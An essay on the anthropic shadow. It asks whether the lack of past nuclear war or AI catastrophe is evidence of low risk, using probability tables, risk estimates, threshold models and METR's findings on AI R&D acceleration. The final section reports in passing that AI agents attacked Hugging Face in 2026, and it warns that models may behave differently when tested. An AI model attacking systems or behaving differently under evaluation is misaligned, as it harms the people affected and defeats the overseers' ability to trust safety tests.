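The anthropic shadow is strongest for disasters that kill everyone, and nuclear war probably isn't one of them. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post about mutually assured destruction, points out that this selection effect is only as strong as the ratio of today's population to the population a nuclear war would have left. If many people would have survived, we could easily have been among them, looking back on the war.

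Reed accepts this and supposes that a nuclear war would reduce the population by 95 percent. If a share X of worlds have had a war, and A and B are the average populations of worlds with and without one, the share of people who have a war in their past is

AX / (AX + B(1 − X)).

Suppose 95 percent of worlds have had a nuclear war, and each of them has 5 percent as many people as a world that escaped one. Then 49 percent of all people would live in worlds that had a war, and slightly more than half would live in worlds that escaped it. Reed takes this to show that our peaceful history is unsurprising.

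But we have to compare how likely our history is under each hypothesis. If only 10 percent of worlds had a war, more than 99 percent of people would have none in their past. So even with Reed's unlimited worlds and narrow reference class, our history favors the safer hypothesis by almost 2 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for less deadly wars. Its third row uses a figure from a commenter under Reed's post, who had read that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people.

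| Population left after a war | Share of people who see no past war, if 95% of worlds had one | The same, if 10% of worlds had one | Ratio in favor of the safer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 5% | 51% | 99% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 37.5% | 12% | 96% | 7.8 to 1 |
| Everyone | 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 |

The full shadow appears only in the top row. If 3 billion people would survive, the record keeps much of its strength as evidence of low risk, even for someone who accepts every assumption behind the shadow. Under SIA the ratio is 18 to 1 in all four rows, because SIA weights each hypothesis by how many people would be in our position if it were true.

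Defenders of the anthropic shadow can weaken this evidence by counting only people who think about anthropic reasoning. Another commenter guessed that a war that halved the population might leave only a tenth of the scientists. Using one-tenth in the formula gives a ratio of 2.9 to 1, which is weaker evidence but still favors safety.

Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a related observation. If nuclear wars were very common and people usually rebuilt afterward, most observers would find traces of mass deaths from an earlier war. We find none, and the anthropic shadow can't explain their absence.

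### Has the danger stayed the same?

Published estimates of nuclear risk vary widely. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge University research center CRASSH, lists several older ones. In 2008 Hellman put the annual chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02 to 0.5 percent. In 2013 Anthony Barrett and colleagues gave a range of 0.001 to 7 percent for war between the United States and Russia. Carl Lundgren estimated that the risk had averaged more than 1 percent a year over 66 years, while a 2015 survey of expert opinion gave a figure of about 0.05 percent. The survival record counts heavily against the top of Barrett's range, since at 7 percent a year the chance of 77 years without a war is only 0.4 percent, but it does little to settle the rest of the disagreement.

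*The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (Wildeford, 2022) estimates the risk of nuclear war between 2022 and 2032. Wildeford counted ten past incidents that could have led to an accidental nuclear exchange. He started with a guess that such an incident had a 10 percent chance of escalating, and lowered it to about 5 percent because none of the ten did. With a 28 percent chance of another incident during the decade, the chance of an accidental exchange came to about 2 percent. After adding deliberate war and averaging in expert forecasts, he arrived at 6 percent for the decade, or roughly 0.6 percent a year. One commenter said that the 5 percent should be higher because we can't observe the worlds where an incident escalated, but this correction is a mistake if Crisford is right.

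All such uses of the past rely on the constant-rate assumption, that future risk will be about what past risk was. We can't test this assumption using the absence of war, which is evidence almost entirely about the total risk over the period, not about when the risk was high. Suppose the annual risk was 2 percent from 1949 to 1991 and has been 0.1 percent since. The chance of no war in the whole period is then 41 percent. If the risk was instead 0.1 percent during the Cold War and has been 2 percent since, the chance is 47 percent. The absence of war is therefore almost as likely in the first history as in the second, although today's risk is twenty times greater in the second.

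Near misses are more useful here because their dates can show whether they have become less frequent. Wildeford found that they became much rarer after the 1960s and that none had occurred since 1995. If ten incidents had been equally likely to fall in any year from 1949 to 2022, the chance that all of them would come by 1995 would be about 1 percent. There are also physical reasons to expect a decline. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, and better sensors are less likely to mistake weather for missiles.

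However, the list of incidents is almost certainly incomplete. A commenter replying to Wildeford noted that six of the ten were purely American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. None involved the other seven nuclear states, probably more because those states are secretive than because they are safe. American documents generally become public only after about 25 years, so we are least likely to know about recent incidents, and this delay may explain part of the apparent decline.

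Other commenters doubted that the decline would continue. Warning systems have become larger networks with more places to fail, and the United States and Russia now face a third major nuclear power. One commenter guessed that China's adoption of launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors report an attack and before any missile lands, could raise the risk of accidental war by at least half. Most of the 77 years passed under a two-sided standoff, so surviving them is weak evidence about how safe a three-sided one will be.

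## What past safety does and does not show about AI

Millions of people began using capable AI systems after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the four years since. There are four reasons to think this is weak evidence about the danger. First, anyone who looks back on those years must have survived them. Second, four years is a short time. Third, the systems of 2026 are very different from those of 2022. Fourth, AI may become dangerous only when it is more capable than any system built so far, in which case even many safe years with weaker systems would not show whether the stronger ones are safe.

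Of the four reasons, only the one about survivors is the anthropic shadow. Crisford applied his argument to nuclear war, but it doesn't depend on what causes the catastrophe. If it is right, we should learn as much from four years without an AI catastrophe as a Martian watching Earth would. The other three reasons would apply to the Martian too, so Crisford's argument doesn't affect them.

### Luck and prophecy

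Nuclear treaties and laboratory safety rules are popular models for controlling AI because they seem to have worked. Some people use the anthropic shadow to question this evidence, arguing that the world would look the same to us whether our chance of surviving had been 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion.

The past would look the same either way, but survival is 10 billion times more probable if the chance was 1 in 100, so it strongly favors that hypothesis. Most nuclear wars would have left many witnesses, and so would nuclear accidents and laboratory leaks. Anyone who doubts that arms treaties are a good model for AI needs a different reason, such as a difference between AI and weapons.

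Anatoly Karlin (2025) applies the idea to the future in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. Karlin uses the strong self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, past, present and future. A history in which humanity survives the arrival of human-level AI could contain vastly more of these moments than one that ends soon, so Karlin infers that we are probably in a history where humanity survives.

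Suppose also that human-level AI is close and would probably kill everyone. Then something must delay it. Karlin suggests this could be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, or a bioterrorist attack linked to AI that creates a global taboo against AI. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay human-level AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

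The usual argument is that survivors underestimate the danger, but Karlin's version implies that they will go on surviving. A commenter called Ape in the coat compared this to believing that a psychic power granted by God protects civilization, and concluded that a theory with such implications is probably wrong. Another commenter, avturchin, thought that even on Karlin's assumptions a five-year delay would be far too short, because it would have to last about 1,000 years for the people living after the war to greatly outnumber those before it. Karlin accepts that the assumption may be false, and that people might then build the AI and die.

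We also know that we live before human-level AI has transformed the world. Given this, the doomsday argument under self-sampling counts against a long future, which is the opposite of Karlin's conclusion. SIA cancels the doomsday effect but doesn't predict survival either, because a doomed history and a surviving one have equally many people in the 2020s. These numbers would change in a scenario Karlin mentions, where surviving civilizations run so many simulations of their past that most people who seem to live in the 2020s are simulated. But then the prediction depends on a guess about simulations, and humanity's survival record doesn't support that guess.

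### A long record and a short one

If we treat survival as ordinary evidence, its strength depends partly on the length of the record. The table shows the 95 percent upper bound on annual risk, which is the constant annual risk at which a safe record would have a 5 percent chance of occurring.

| Record | Safe years | 95% upper bound on annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
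| No war between nuclear powers using nuclear weapons | 77 | 3.8% |
| No catastrophe from widely used AI | 4 | 53% |

AI's safety record so far rules out very little. Even if the annual risk were 10 percent, there would be a 66 percent chance of getting through four years safely. Lowering the upper bound on the annual risk to 1 percent would take about 300 safe years.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the record of human survival to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has identified. Humanity would be almost certain to survive 200,000 years if the annual risk were negligible, but the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 10 at a constant annual risk above 1 in 87,000, and less than 1 in a million at a risk above 1 in 14,000.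 Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

They also worried that selection could distort these estimates. A species may take a long time to develop language, writing and science, so any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has already survived a long time. They modeled this delay in four ways. In the simplest, the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for selection at most doubles the upper bounds. But if the delay is always nearly 200,000 years, the correction leaves the record almost useless as evidence.

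Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected the fixed delay as implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could probably have gone faster.

Thomas argues that the record would be good evidence even with a fixed delay. The correction takes it for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and so discards what that fact tells us about the risk. Let μ be the extinction rate, t the 200,000 years so far, and S the time humanity needs to produce observers. We know both that humanity has lasted for t and that S is no longer than t. The chance of both is

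P(S ≤ t) × exp(−μt).

For natural hazards, the time needed to produce observers doesn't depend on the extinction rate. The first factor is therefore the same for every μ and cancels, as Qᵏ did in Crisford's argument, so the original estimate needs no correction.

None of this puts an upper bound on the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they warn against dismissing new ones, including artificial general intelligence. As with nuclear war, survival bounds only the average risk over the whole period. Suppose AI had posed a 10 percent annual risk of extinction for the last four years and none before that. The average over 200,000 years would be about 0.0002 percent a year, well below the bound in the table.

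Our ancestors' survival record is more useful for assessing a natural danger that modern life has made worse. A natural disease could pose an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times more dangerous than the record allows. We can ask whether travel and crowded cities could have done that, but we can't make the same comparison for AI because it has no natural version that our ancestors survived.

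### A threshold nobody has crossed

Even a much longer safe record with AI might not show that the risk is low, because the danger could begin only above some level of capability. In an example with invented figures, someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the steady hypothesis, AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Under the threshold hypothesis, there is no risk until AI reaches a certain level of capability, and then the risk is 30 percent a year. Four years then pass without a catastrophe, with AI still below the threshold.

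The steady hypothesis gave those four years a probability of 81 percent and the threshold hypothesis gave them 100 percent, so the probability of the threshold hypothesis rises from 50 to 55 percent. The forecast for a year past the threshold, which averages the two hypotheses, rises from 17.5 to 18.8 percent.

| Safe years below the threshold | Probability of the threshold hypothesis | Risk in another year below it | Risk in a year past it |
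|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 2.2% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 74% | 1.3% | 23.4% |
| 50 | 93% | 0.4% | 28.2% |

As Crisford's argument implies, each safe year lowers the estimated risk of another year like it. But it is also evidence against the steady hypothesis, under which the danger past the threshold would be milder, so the estimated risk past the threshold rises. This isn't an anthropic effect, since a Martian with the same two hypotheses would reach the same estimates. An engineer would reason the same way about a cable that might wear out a little every day or might snap only under a heavy load.

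A coin game adapted from an online debate about the anthropic shadow shows what kind of safe record would be evidence of low risk. The coin is equally likely to be fair, with a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, or to have a 0 on both sides. You toss the same coin repeatedly and die if it lands on 1. Your chance of dying on the first toss is 25 percent, but after seven zeros in a row, your chance of dying on the next toss is 1 in 258, or about 0.4 percent.

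Now suppose there is a second coin of the same uncertain kind, which you can't see, and you die only if both coins land on 1. If the visible coin lands on 0 in all seven tosses, you survive whatever the hidden coin does, so you learn nothing about it. If someone then sets the visible coin to 1 and tosses only the hidden coin, your chance of dying is still 25 percent. If the visible coin had instead landed on 1 all seven times, surviving would have shown you that the hidden coin landed on 0 each time, and your chance of dying on the next toss would be 0.4 percent.

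One participant in the debate had thought a game of this kind was a real case of the anthropic shadow. The reply replaced death in the game with finding a diamond in a box. A player who has found no diamond knows as little about the hidden coin as a player who has survived the original game, so the danger of dying does not cause the ignorance.

For AI, the visible coin represents whether a system could cause a catastrophe, and the hidden coin represents whether it would if it could. Past safety is evidence about the hidden coin only to the extent that past systems could have caused a catastrophe.

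### How fast AI is changing

The constant-rate assumption looks especially doubtful for AI in 2026. METR, an organization that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration (summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

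METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

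At twice the old pace, AI would improve as much in two years as it used to in four, so the next few years may not resemble the last four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, however.

It is also hard to know which levels of capability the safe record covers. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that companies use internally but haven't released. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Even specialists can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in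 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

People in the AI industry can consider today's models fairly safe and still expect serious danger soon. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hubinger described current risks as low but put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's main worry was superintelligence created by AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost.

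A constant risk of 10 percent over a decade would be about 1 percent a year, starting now. Hubinger's view is closer to the threshold hypothesis, which predicts that the years before such systems exist will be safe, so the safe record so far is not evidence against Hubinger's view.

The survival record isn't evidence for the 10 percent figure either. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to treat Hubinger's number as a personal judgment, but the objection applies equally to anyone who confidently gives a very low number. The survival record can't settle the disagreement, because four safe years favor an annual risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by only 1.04 to 1.

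### When a safe record is reassuring

There is still a reasonable case for taking some comfort from the record, because AI became much more capable during those four years and passed many levels at which a catastrophe could have begun.

Suppose there were ten levels of AI capability ahead in 2022, and someone gave a 50 percent chance that one of them would prove fatal, with each level equally likely to be the fatal one. If AI has safely passed four levels, the chance that a fatal level still lies ahead falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. However, the chance that the very next level is fatal rises from 5 to 6.25 percent, because fewer levels remain that could be the fatal one. This person should be more optimistic about AI overall, but slightly more worried about the next level.

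The record is more reassuring if the danger grows gradually. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely at first: AI is safe at every level, or it has a 5 percent annual risk now and a 30 percent annual risk past the threshold. Four safe years make the second possibility less likely, which lowers the forecast for a year past the threshold from 15 to 13.5 percent. The same four years raised the forecast in the earlier example because a risk now meant a smaller risk later.

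Past safety is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the behavior of weaker systems predicts the behavior of stronger ones. It probably does for some kinds of misuse, since systems that could help criminals carry out small attacks would usually come before one that could help with a huge attack. It is less clear whether it does for the danger that worries Hubinger, because systems that can't improve themselves without people provide little direct evidence about what would happen if they could.

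### What AI incidents could add

Smaller incidents could show whether the danger is growing gradually. In 2026, AI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TMTPost reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saw this as a warning that AI companies should coordinate more closely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he had to restart his post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), partly because he had been unaware of the incident's "more disturbing aspects" when he began it.

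As with nuclear near misses, the number of AI incidents means little unless we know how close each one came to something worse. But AI incidents can leave better evidence than a confrontation on a submarine. For example, METR has investigated the behavior, reasoning and collaboration of the AI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. Developers can also put the same model in a similar situation many times. If it never did anything worse in 1,000 realistic trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of its doing so would be about 0.3 percent per trial. However, a model might behave differently in a test, and the result wouldn't necessarily apply to its successors.

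The reason an incident stayed small also matters. If a system stopped only because it lacked the ability to go further, the harmless outcome is little evidence of safety, because a more capable system might continue. A system that could have done much more damage but didn't provides some evidence about how capable systems behave. Incidents that became more serious as AI improved would suggest that the danger is gradual, and would give people some warning. A lack of reported incidents would be less informative, because companies may not disclose the ones they contain.
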